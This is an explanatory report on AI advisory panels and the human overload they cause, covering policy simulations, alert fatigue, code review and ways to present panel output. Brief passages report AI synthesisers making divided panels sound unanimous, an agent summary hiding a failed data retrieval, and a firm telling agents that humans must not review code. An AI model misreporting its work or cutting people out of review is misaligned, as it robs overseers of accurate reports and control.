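The shopkeeper and the resident might both accept exemptions for deliveries but disagree about banning customers' cars. The official would then receive the reasons for each position and measures of its likely effects. One optional module can search the web for background before the debate, and another can simulate a policy's consequences.

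The initial choice of agents limits what the debate covers. If the system doesn't create an agent for a disabled driver, the debate may never mention that person's needs, however carefully the other agents argue. Users can choose the participants themselves, but then they need to know whose view is missing.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested the system in three ways. In the first test, it analysed new policy proposals. In the second, it attempted to reproduce the outcome of a past policy debate using web pages from before the debate ended. Because the model might have learned that outcome in training, in the third test they changed the details of past cases to see whether the proposals changed accordingly. They report no accuracy figures for these tests and no study with policymakers.

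Even a perfect score in the second test would show only that the system could predict officials' decisions. Those officials may have overlooked someone, which is the mistake KITA AI should help to prevent. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also warn that the agents carry the biases of the underlying models, so nobody should treat the agents' debate as a public consultation.

An argument between simulated people may reflect how the designers set it up. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes an "AI Council" in which an agent that values security is always assigned to defend the first policy option, a risk-taker the second and a pragmatist the third. Their disagreement can bring out arguments, but it isn't evidence that the policy would divide the public, because the agents would disagree about any policy. Other agents then read the debate and evaluate the options independently, so their disagreements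 are more informative.

Researchers have begun to compare policy simulations with real events. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, collected 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. They asked models to predict whether each policy would pass, whom it would affect and whether it would help or harm them, using only evidence from before the decision. Giving one model all the evidence worked better than dividing the task among several agents. When simulated participants interacted, they changed their actions because others had brought new options to their attention, not because others had persuaded them.

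This result supports using a single model for forecasts, but a policymaker might still want a panel to suggest options. If new options are the main benefit, asking several models for a list, without a debate, may be enough.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared a simulation with a real deliberative poll in South Korea, in which members of the public gave their opinions before and after studying and discussing an issue. The researchers concluded that a simulation can display the visible features of deliberation without matching the population's views, and that neither those features nor a match in views shows that the agents changed position because of one another's arguments. An official can't tell from a lively, balanced transcript alone how closely it resembles a discussion among real citizens.

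### How far laboratory findings carry over

Findings about AI advisers carry over to professional work more easily than findings about the people they advise. If two models make the same mistake, their agreement is as misleading to a surgeon as to a student. But the strength of the user's reaction to that agreement depends on what they already know, how often they have used the models and the consequences of a wrong decision.

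Expertise doesn't have a consistent effect. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, people who had become better at the task through practice did worse when they saw the AI's full output. In the Aristotle trial, the most experienced managers may have been the only ones whose plans improved with the three agents. This may be because the fact-checkers had practised the task itself, while the managers had general experience but didn't necessarily know much about restaurant waste. The managers may have known how to judge a business plan but still needed ideas for this one.

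Tests should involve professionals working on the kinds of problems they handle in their jobs. The tests should also last longer, since a doctor who uses a panel every day may learn where it fails, or may gradually stop checking it. Camuffo and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so their trial can't show which is more likely.

The researchers who ran the trial with managers recommend recording how often managers revise a decision, how they spend their time and what information they look for, because people's own accounts of how much they rely on AI may be inaccurate. For now, the trial offers more support for a plain chat with one model than for a chat that looks the same but uses several agents the user can't see, except perhaps for managers with long experience.

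A trial of KITA AI could use policy proposals for which researchers had already interviewed the people affected. Some officials would receive the system's report, others an equally long answer from one model, and a third group would work alone for the same time. The researchers could then count how many of the real objections each official identified and how many imaginary ones they added, and check whether they changed the proposal to deal with the real ones.

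## How too much output defeats the purpose

Most experiments with AI panels keep the advice short. Participants in the Tokyo experiment read a brief explanation from each adviser, and the debates about science and technology limited each turn to 100 words. Panels in everyday use have no such limits. A decision-maker can request another adviser or another round in a few seconds, but has no more time to read and check the responses. A longer output can therefore contain more useful points and still lead to a worse decision.

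### The time it takes to read

Suppose five agents discuss a decision for three rounds, and each writes 800 words per round:

5 × 3 × 800 = 12,000 words

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, the transcript takes about 50 minutes to read, compared with a little over three minutes for one 800-word answer.

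Reading faster doesn't solve this problem. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have different "reading gears" other than reading and scanning. Someone who gets through 12,000 words in 15 minutes has scanned most of them. That may be enough to find a name or a figure, but it is a poor way to follow an argument.

The 50 minutes also don't include any checking. If a manager has an hour for the decision and each check takes five minutes, there is time for two checks after reading the whole transcript, compared with eleven after reading one adviser's answer.

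Dai and Liu (2026), in *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload*, give a simple formula for what happens once there is more material than a person can attend to:

useful items taken in = share of items that are relevant × number of items the person can attend to

The formula assumes that people can't tell in advance which items are relevant. Suppose a quarter of a panel's points are relevant to the decision and the manager can take in 20 points. The manager then takes in five relevant points whether the panel produces 40 or 80, but has twice as much to sort through with 80. If the later rounds are mostly padding, the share of relevant points falls and the manager takes in fewer than five.

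Dai and Liu tested the formula on 90 language-model agents playing university applicants in China, not on people. Giving the agents twenty online items to read raised their reported anxiety without improving their applications.

### The time it takes to check

A list of findings is much shorter than a transcript, but the principal still has to check each one. Suppose a draft has four real errors. Each critic finds each error half the time, independently of the other critics, and adds three false alarms that no other critic raises. One critic will then report two real errors among five findings on average. With five critics, the chance that all of them miss a particular error is only 0.5⁵, or about 3%:

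real errors found = 4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 3.9

false alarms = 5 × 3 = 15

After merging the duplicates, the principal has a list of about 19 findings. The list contains nearly every real error, but 21% of its findings are correct, compared with 40% for one critic.

A principal who checks the whole list benefits from the extra critics. But suppose there is time for only ten checks, and the list is in no particular order:

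real errors confirmed = 10 × 3.9 / 18.9 = 2.1

That is about the same as with one critic, whose whole list takes only five checks. The table gives the averages for panels of each size.

| Critics | Real errors on the list | Findings on the list | Real errors confirmed in ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 2.4 |
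| 5 | 3.9 | 18.9 | 2.1 |

This reader does best with two critics. A third adds, on average, half a real error and three false alarms, which makes the list too long to check in full. A reader with time for only five checks would confirm about 1.0 real errors with five critics, compared with 1.8 with one.

The example favors large panels by assuming that the critics miss errors independently. Critics that overlook the same errors would find fewer than 3.9 of them and could still produce 15 false alarms. The example also assumes that the principal always judges findings correctly, but the experts who checked the teaching-video panel did not always do so.

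### What overloaded readers do

Research on information overload long predates language models. Dai and Liu cite reviews which found that more information improves decisions up to a point and makes them worse beyond it. In *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, Hwang and Lin (1999) combined 31 experiments on predicting bankruptcies. People's predictions became less accurate when they received more varied information or more repetition. The finding about variety is a problem for panels, since variety is the main reason to consult more than one adviser.

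The harm does not always occur, however. One meta-analysis of whether too many options put people off choosing found an average effect close to zero. A later one found a reliable effect after accounting for conditions such as the difficulty of the task.

Some people skim when they have too much to read. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce intermediate steps and results faster than people can meaningfully review them. They cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to know what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of reading, but someone who reads only the plan will miss any step that the agent carried out differently.

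Other readers may follow the majority, since counting votes is the quickest way to use a long discussion. At least one participant in Tokyo described doing this, although the advice there was short. There seems to be no direct test of whether people count votes more when advisers write more. Dai and Liu cite work by Hills suggesting that limited attention favours both social information and information that fits what people already believe, so an overloaded principal might equally fall back on their first opinion. Someone who only counts votes gains nothing from the advisers' reasoning and can't notice if three of them relied on the same article.

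A third response is to approve by habit. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying attention to the requests. Time pressure can have a similar effect without any AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

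Software teams have the same problem on a large scale. Another developer normally reviews a change before it becomes part of a program, but AI now writes changes faster than people can review them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured the problem at 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. They were also less likely to review AI-assisted changes at all, typically by about 8 percentage points.

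The number of comments is an imperfect measure of attention, because cleaner code needs fewer. Comments on changes with no detectable AI use also fell, to 46% of the earlier rate, though some of those changes probably involved AI that the researchers couldn't detect. But developers' own accounts in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest tiredness and shallow or skipped reviews. The software company StrongDM has gone further and told its agents that humans must not review the code.

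### Ignoring everything: the case of medical alerts

The last response to too much output is to stop reading it. The best evidence on this comes from hospital software that warns doctors about problems such as drugs that may interact. Doctors can accept or override these alerts, and *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96%. The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", in which people respond less to warnings after receiving too many.

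Doctors who override an alert may still act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. In 33% of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in 27% that they would adjust the dose as recommended. Some of these doctors may have picked a convenient reason from a menu, but others presumably took the warning into account.

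Many alerts also deserve to be overridden. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They chose types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts is probably higher. At that 7.3% rate, a doctor has to examine about 14 alerts to find one that matters. Dismissing them all is quick and usually right, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that this can become a habit, leading doctors to dismiss alerts that could prevent harm.

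Ancker and colleagues tested what drives this behaviour by analysing about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. These went to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders.

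If the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance rate, adding another could fail to increase the number accepted. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit.

The study also found that clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer alerts, and that responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Both results are evidence against the simplest idea of fatigue. An earlier review cited by Ancker and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but in another earlier study, the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

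More recent research relies partly on self-reports. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. One who had given up on the alerts completely said they felt no fatigue, explaining that "we don't rely on those alerts".

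Unlike hospital software, a panel gives advice when the principal asks for it, usually at a convenient moment. People may therefore be more patient with it, at least at first. An organisation would lose this advantage if it made employees consult a panel on every plan.

### Financial analysts with a new AI tool

Alerts interrupt people, and studies of alerts seldom measure whether the final decisions were right. A study of financial analysts offers better evidence on both counts, because the analysts chose to use the information and their forecasts were checked against later earnings.

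In December 2023 FactSet, which sells financial data, added a generative AI tool called Mercury to its platform at no extra charge. Analysts could ask it questions in ordinary language and have it produce charts and presentations from FactSet's databases. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examined reports published between January 2022 and October 2024, using 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covered. It used difference-in-differences, comparing how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period.

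The FactSet reports became richer, drawing on 26% more sources, covering 24% more topics and using 21% more methods of analysis. Analysts also became more likely to publish them within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' recent forecasts for the same company, by 0.157 standard deviations of those analysts' errors. The reports also prompted less trading in the companies' shares.

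If too much information was to blame, the busiest analysts should have suffered most. Xue and colleagues tested this in three ways:

| Measure of workload | Change in accuracy, heavier workload | Change in accuracy, lighter workload |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies the analyst follows | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Size of the analyst's team (smaller means heavier workload) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Forecasts revised for two or more companies that day | −0.205 | −0.066 |

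Accuracy fell significantly on all three measures under the heavier workload, but on none under the lighter one. The difference between the two workloads was less certain. Even in a one-sided test, it was significant at the usual threshold only for the number of companies (p = 0.029), not for team size (p = 0.069) or busy days (p = 0.092).

Another possible explanation is that the AI supplied worse information. To test this, the researchers trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to forecast earnings from the companies' accounts, recent forecasts and the signals in the reports. Its accuracy did not fall for FactSet reports after the launch. The positive and negative signals in the reports also predicted later earnings as well as before, although they contradicted one another more often. Analysts seem to have had information as good as before but more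 trouble combining it.

The main weakness is that Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet, but not which analysts used Mercury. Analysts also chose their own data provider, and the share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled, so the reports before and after the launch may differ in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Mercury is also a single tool, so the study is evidence about the amount of information rather than about hearing several opinions. The study still matches the problem with panels unusually closely, because the written output improved while the human judgment based on it got worse.

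### What workers report

The best-known figures on overload from AI come from a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies, which Bedard, Kropp and colleagues describe in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that work requiring a lot of AI oversight, such as reading and interpreting a model's text, was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity with four or more.

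These figures are weak evidence that overseeing AI causes overload. The workers rated their own effort, fatigue and productivity, and nobody measured their decisions. The survey is also correlational, and people in demanding jobs may have both more AI to oversee and more reasons to be tired. BCG, a consultancy, advises companies on how to introduce AI, and its researchers recommend remedies that consultancies sell, such as redesigning jobs and training employees.

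Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced "mental fatigue that results from excessive use" or oversight of AI tools. The question's wording is also a problem, because to answer yes, users had to decide for themselves that AI had caused their fatigue.

The survey is more useful for its descriptions of overload. A finance director who had spent a long time going back and forth with AI "couldn't even comprehend if what I had created even made sense" and had to stop until the next day. According to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*, a senior engineering manager who used several tools to weigh technical decisions described constant switching and checking, and the manager's effort had moved from solving the problem to managing the tools.

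### Twice as much code, with no more of it undone

More output does not always lead to visibly worse results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many code changes per engineer with the help of AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

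The share of changes that later had to be undone did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base.

People did a much smaller share of the reviewing. The number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

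| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing wrong. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to acceptance, so reviewers didn't approve them more readily than others.

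These results may mean that the company didn't need all the reviewing it used to do. If most changes are sound and automated review catches many of the faults, a person who skims may miss little. Similarly, if a panel's advisers are nearly always right, a principal who approves its recommendation after a glance might also make good decisions most of the time.

A team can only undo a mistake that somebody has noticed. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. The measures rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a gradual decline. The company they studied was also especially favourable for AI because it had many new projects and unlimited budgets for the tools. It could reverse a bad change in minutes, but a furniture maker can't reverse a €400,000 purchase of vans that quickly.

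### When overload is likely

Overload is more likely when findings are numerous, mostly false, repetitive, unranked or hard to check, or when time is short, and each of these conditions makes the others worse.

In the example with four errors, precision mattered more than the number of critics. If each critic raised one false alarm instead of three, five critics would produce about nine findings. The reader could get through them all in ten checks and would confirm 3.9 real errors instead of 2.1, which would make five critics clearly better than one.

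Repetition takes up reading time, and in the medical study it was associated with lower acceptance. But when critics work independently, repetition is also evidence that a finding is real. In the example, every finding that two or more critics report is real, because no two critics raise the same false alarm. A reader who started with those findings would confirm about 3.5 real errors in ten checks. This approach works much less well if the critics are copies of one model, because they may repeat a false alarm as readily as a real error. An alert that the same software shows twice for the same patient adds no information.

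The developers and the analysts may have fared so differently because code is easier to check than financial signals. Programmers can run a change and see whether it works, so they don't have to understand every line to catch a serious fault. An analyst who reads six favourable signals and five unfavourable ones has no such test, and learns which mattered only when the company reports its earnings. Most decisions that people would take to a panel are more like the analyst's. A manager can confirm the wage total in the van plan within seconds, and could check even 19 such findings in a few minutes. But finding out whether the retailer will leave could take days, and a manager who has just read 12,000 words may decide without asking.

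## How to present a panel's output so that a person can use it

A panel can help or hinder the person it advises, depending on what it shows, in what order and at what length. The usual recommendations are to have the person record their own judgment before seeing the advice, limit the number of advisers, merge duplicate findings, rank the rest, show the strongest dissent and keep the full texts available. Researchers have tested some of these on people, mostly with a single AI adviser, but others have only been proposed.

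### Before the advice arrives

Someone who writes down an answer and a confidence level before reading the panel's advice can see afterwards what the panel changed. It is less clear whether this also improves the decision. Tsuchiya and Baba had every participant write these down first, so their experiment can't show whether doing so helped.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) comes closer to a test. It compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides, with one in which people and the AI judge each case separately, so that the AI can't influence the human judgments, and a human approves the final choice. In a comparison covering more than 50,000 human choices, separate judgments led to more accurate decisions, even when people in the usual arrangement also received explanations. The exception was when people's own accuracy was no better than a coin flip.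 People who saw the advice had trouble telling good advice from bad, and overall followed it too rarely.

This result supports keeping the first judgment independent, but it doesn't show that writing it down is enough. Recording an answer, reading the advice and then revising the answer is the usual arrangement. It may work better to ask a colleague who hasn't seen the advice to judge the cases where the principal and the panel disagree.

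A Tokyo study directly tested how the number of AI advisers affects people's decisions. Three advisers improved some decisions, while five did not clearly improve any. Sasahara and colleagues point out that adding advisers and showing their verdicts are separate design decisions. A system could consult nine models and show the person only the vote and the best reason on each side.

### Merging and ranking the findings

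In the earlier example of five critics, merging duplicates cut the list from 25 findings to about 19. No experiment seems to have tested whether merging helps people decide. It saves reading, but each merged finding should still list how many advisers raised it and what evidence each one used. Otherwise the principal can't tell whether three advisers reached it independently or all relied on the same web page.

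Ranking matters more when there isn't time to check everything. Suppose the managers in the van example will buy the vans if the purchase pays for itself within four years. The critics report that the wage total is wrong, that a large retailer may leave and that a heading has a spelling mistake. Correcting the wages lengthens the payback period from two years to almost three, so the managers would still buy, but losing the retailer would remove nearly all the saving and they would decide against it. The retailer's possible departure belongs at the top of the list because it could change the decision, even though the wage error is certain.

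No experiment has tested exactly this ranking, but Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *From Text to Trust*. Participants used a profile of seven or eight facts to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. A statistical model recommended an answer, and GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact might have led to that recommendation.

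In the first experiment, 284 people received the recommendation alone, with all the analyses at once, or with analyses one at a time in random order. Neither way of showing the analyses significantly changed people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI. Li and colleagues suggest that the full set was too much to process, and that a random order failed to put the most useful analyses first.

They then built a program to choose the analyses for each person:

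1. It predicted what a person would answer alone and combined this with the AI's recommendation to estimate the right answer.
2. Using data on how earlier participants had reacted, it looked for the analysis that would do most to move the person towards that answer.
3. It showed the analysis, recorded whether the person agreed with it, and continued until no remaining analysis was likely to help.

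In a second experiment with 844 people, those who saw the selected analyses followed wrong recommendations less often than every other group that had AI advice. They were also clearly more accurate than people who saw a random order, on both income and reoffending. They were clearly more accurate than people who saw everything at once only on reoffending, and than people who saw the recommendation alone only on income.

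Selection also beat a simpler ranking of facts by how much they had influenced the AI's recommendation. So the reasons that most influence a panel's advice may not be the ones that help a person judge it.

People also had less to read on the income task, where they saw an average of 3.0 selected analyses per case, compared with 4.9 in random order. But brevity alone doesn't explain the benefit. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave all groups about the same number of analyses, and people with the selected ones were still more accurate.

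The program worked by steering people. On the income task, 51% of the analyses it displayed supported the AI's recommendation when that recommendation was right, but only 21% did when it was wrong. Li and colleagues warn that someone with bad intentions could use the same method to push people towards a harmful decision. Even a program built with good intentions can help only if it estimates the right answer well. A fixed rule that the principal knows, such as ranking by effect on the payback period, is less powerful but much easier to check.

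### Showing the strongest dissent

When advisers disagree, the person deciding needs to see both the vote and the best argument for the losing side. Researchers have tested parts of this idea. In a Tokyo study, a single dissenting vote made people less likely to follow the majority, whether or not the majority was right. In some experiments, debates helped people stick with correct answers. But there seems to be no test of a panel that shows its majority verdict alongside only the strongest objection.

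Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority's warning visible if it identifies a potentially serious risk, even when the system presents a single reconciled answer. This makes sense because missing a serious risk does more harm than checking a false alarm. If four advisers label a scan harmless and one flags a possible tumour, a short check may be worthwhile even if the warning is probably wrong.

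If the chair decides which dissent is strongest, it may choose an objection that is easy to dismiss. A safer design would let a dissenting adviser state its own objection in two or three sentences and quote the evidence for it.

### What a chair's synthesis leaves out

Five answers of 800 words take about 17 minutes to read, while a chair's 200-word synthesis takes less than one. The risk is that the principal can't see what the chair removed.

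In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used an AI auditor to examine 14,400 runs of six medical multi-agent systems on questions with known answers. In 5.1% of cases, an agent had the right answer but the system kept a wrong majority answer. The rate was 17% to 19% at the synthesis and decision steps of second and third rounds. Cases that reach those rounds are probably harder, so the higher rate doesn't prove that longer discussion causes systems to lose right answers.

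In 28.8% of cases, the system treated an agent's role as evidence that the agent was right. In one case, two specialists chose answer A for a pelvic scan, but the synthesising model followed the agent labelled a radiologist and answered B.

A chair can also make a divided panel sound certain. In another case, three specialists chose the same answer but relied on incompatible rules for staging a cancer. The chair's synthesis described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Counting votes would not have revealed the conflict either, since all three votes agreed. Zhu and colleagues found neglected contradictions of this kind in 5.5% of cases. Software that merges duplicate findings can hide them too if it matches the conclusions and ignores the reasons.

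The auditor tended to be too strict. Medical experts checked 200 of its positive findings, spread across ten kinds of failure, and rejected 48, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

A synthesis can consider a minority view, which a majority vote always overrules. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) tested a system in which four agents solve a problem by different methods and a fifth reads their work and gives the final answer. On short-answer questions, the fifth agent compares the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting votes. The system outperformed the same model working alone on three hard benchmarks, but this doesn't show how often the fifth agent chose a correct minority answer. Leaving out agents that suited a task poorly sometimes raised accuracy further, because the remaining answers interfered with one another less.

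For open-ended questions, a synthesis may be worse than a single answer. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) gave 42 tasks in areas such as policy, science and programming to Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet then merged the three answers into one, and AI judges compared the result with a single answer from Claude Opus. The synthesis had a win rate of 18%, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. When AI judges instead picked the best of the three answers without rewriting it, the win rate was 81%.

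The same judges picked and scored those answers, which probably inflated the second figure. With independent AI judges, the win rates were 31% for the synthesis and 61% for the selected answer. The choice of chair may also have mattered, since Sonnet is a smaller model than the Opus model it was compared with. Still, the comparison favours passing on the best answer intact over blending three good ones. No people judged the answers or used them to make decisions.

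Details can disappear even before a chair starts work. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave each agent in a group some of the facts about a moral dilemma or a news issue and tracked which facts survived three rounds of discussion. By the last round, the agents' messages omitted many of the facts that mattered most to the issue, though the loss varied greatly by model. On the news issues, groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% to 73% of these facts, while groups of Qwen 3.5 agents lost 28% to 30%.

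A fact from the first round may be missing from the last, so a chair should receive the original answers as well as the end of the discussion. Wu and colleagues' research panel lost many details because its writer model worked only from notes.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a synthesis come with the vote, the dissenting reasons, any changes between rounds and the remaining contradictions. Sasahara and colleagues propose an experiment comparing three displays: the separate verdicts, the verdicts with the vote margin and a confidence estimate, and one reconciled answer with access to the full panel. Neither group has tested its proposal on people.

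### Keeping the full record within reach

A link to the full texts lets the principal check a synthesis, but few people will read them all. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, studied 14 researchers who used AI agents in their work. Ten said the volume of output from their usual tools overwhelmed them. Thirteen normally skimmed the results for what looked important, and only two read them from beginning to end.

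Atlas is a workspace for reviewing what an agent did during a long task. Its main display is a tree that starts from the research question and branches wherever the agent chose a direction. The tree also shows which directions the agent postponed or rejected, and why. Users can arrange the papers, hypotheses and experiments as a table, a timeline or a map of related topics, and trace any result back to the decision that produced it.

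Each participant reviewed two agent runs on research questions of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes and produced 170 items on average. Both interfaces gave access to the complete transcript, so they differed mainly in how they organised it.

With Atlas, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale, and median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a scale from 0 to 20. The ordinary transcript also contained the rejected directions, but participants had trouble finding them there. One described inspecting so much text as "productive procrastination". Three participants, however, found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary interface.

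Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. One had concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but then saw in the tree, without reading the whole transcript, that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data. The short summary had left out this failure, which made the result worthless.

These ratings describe how well people felt they understood the work. Suh and colleagues did not measure whether participants found more errors or made better research decisions. Most of the work also came from single agents. A panel could use a similar tree to show where its advisers disagreed, but a debate with many rounds might produce a tree as hard to read as the transcript.

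### Advisers that decline to answer

An adviser can also give people less to read by staying silent when it has little to add. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to this. Its 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. The AI advised one group every time, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then compared how often each group accepted advice on the last two decisions.

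| Participants | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when the AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as more expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| All others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among the less expert group could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. Self-rated experts also reported about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes declined, while the others reported no change.

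Withholding some advice seems to have kept the experts from losing interest, rather than making them more receptive than they were at the start. Before the first answer was withheld, experts in both groups accepted corrections to their mistakes at similar rates (57% with constant advice and 61% with selective advice). Afterwards, the rate fell to 41% with constant advice and was 67% with selective advice. An exploratory analysis suggests that the experts' final decisions also became more accurate.

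The participants' belief in their own expertise, which can be unfounded, predicted how they would react to the silences, while their actual accuracy did not.

The experiment made the AI's silence random to isolate its effect, although participants had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful. All of the AI's advice was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. Real advisers are sometimes wrong, and experts who accept more of their advice might also accept more errors. The experiment also did not test a panel, where other advisers could give advice when one is silent. A panel should at least report who declined to advise, because a 2–0 vote with three silent advisers means something different from a 5–0 vote.

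### When to stop adding advisers

Another adviser is worth consulting if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the effort:

increase in the person's accuracy × stakes > cost of reading and checking

The stakes are the difference in value between the right choice and the wrong one. Suppose they are $10,000 and a manager is considering five independent advisers instead of three, each right 70% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises from 78.4% to 83.7%, or 5.3 percentage points:

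0.053 × $10,000 = $530

Two more 800-word answers take about seven minutes to read, and checking one claim in each might take another ten minutes. If the manager's time costs $60 an hour, that comes to $17, and the extra advisers would be worthwhile for any decision with stakes above about $320. The time matters more under a deadline, because the manager could have used those 17 minutes to check three claims in the advice they already had.

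The extra advisers make the majority answer more accurate, which is worth $530 to a manager who follows it. If the manager's own accuracy rises by only half as much, the advisers are worth $265, and if it doesn't rise, they are worth nothing.

People may not use this improvement. Two extra advisers can overturn the majority only if the first three split 2–1 and both extra advisers side with the minority, which always produces a 3–2 vote. The entire $530 therefore depends on people following 3–2 majorities, and the Tokyo participants did not significantly improve after seeing such votes.

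Shared errors lower the figure further. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes them to a hidden bias that leads many agents to the same wrong answer on some questions. Suppose this happens to every adviser on 15% of questions. To be right 70% of the time overall, each adviser must be right on about 82% of the remaining questions, where their errors are independent. The table shows the results for different amounts of shared error, with each adviser's overall accuracy kept at 70%.

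| Questions that all advisers get wrong through shared bias | Correlation of errors | Majority of three right | Majority of five right | Value of two more advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.4% | 83.7% | $530 |
| 15% | 0.41 | 78.0% | 81.5% | $350 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 74.0% | 74.8% | $75 |

The correlation in the second row is close to the 0.42 that Chen measured among different models of similar quality, and the correlation in the third row is close to the 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. Other patterns of shared error would give somewhat different values. In the third row, a manager who used half the improvement would gain about $38 for $17 of effort. With stakes of $2,000, the gain would be less than $8, so the manager should stop at three.

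The manager can save effort by consulting the advisers in stages. If the first three agree, the manager doesn't need two more to settle the vote, because they can't change the majority. With independent advisers, this happens 37% of the time. If the first three split 2–1, asking two more raises the majority's accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. On a $10,000 decision, that improvement is worth $840 if the manager follows the final majority.

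The manager should adopt this rule before seeing any answers. Someone who asks for more advice only when the panel disagrees with them will tend to stop as soon as it agrees.
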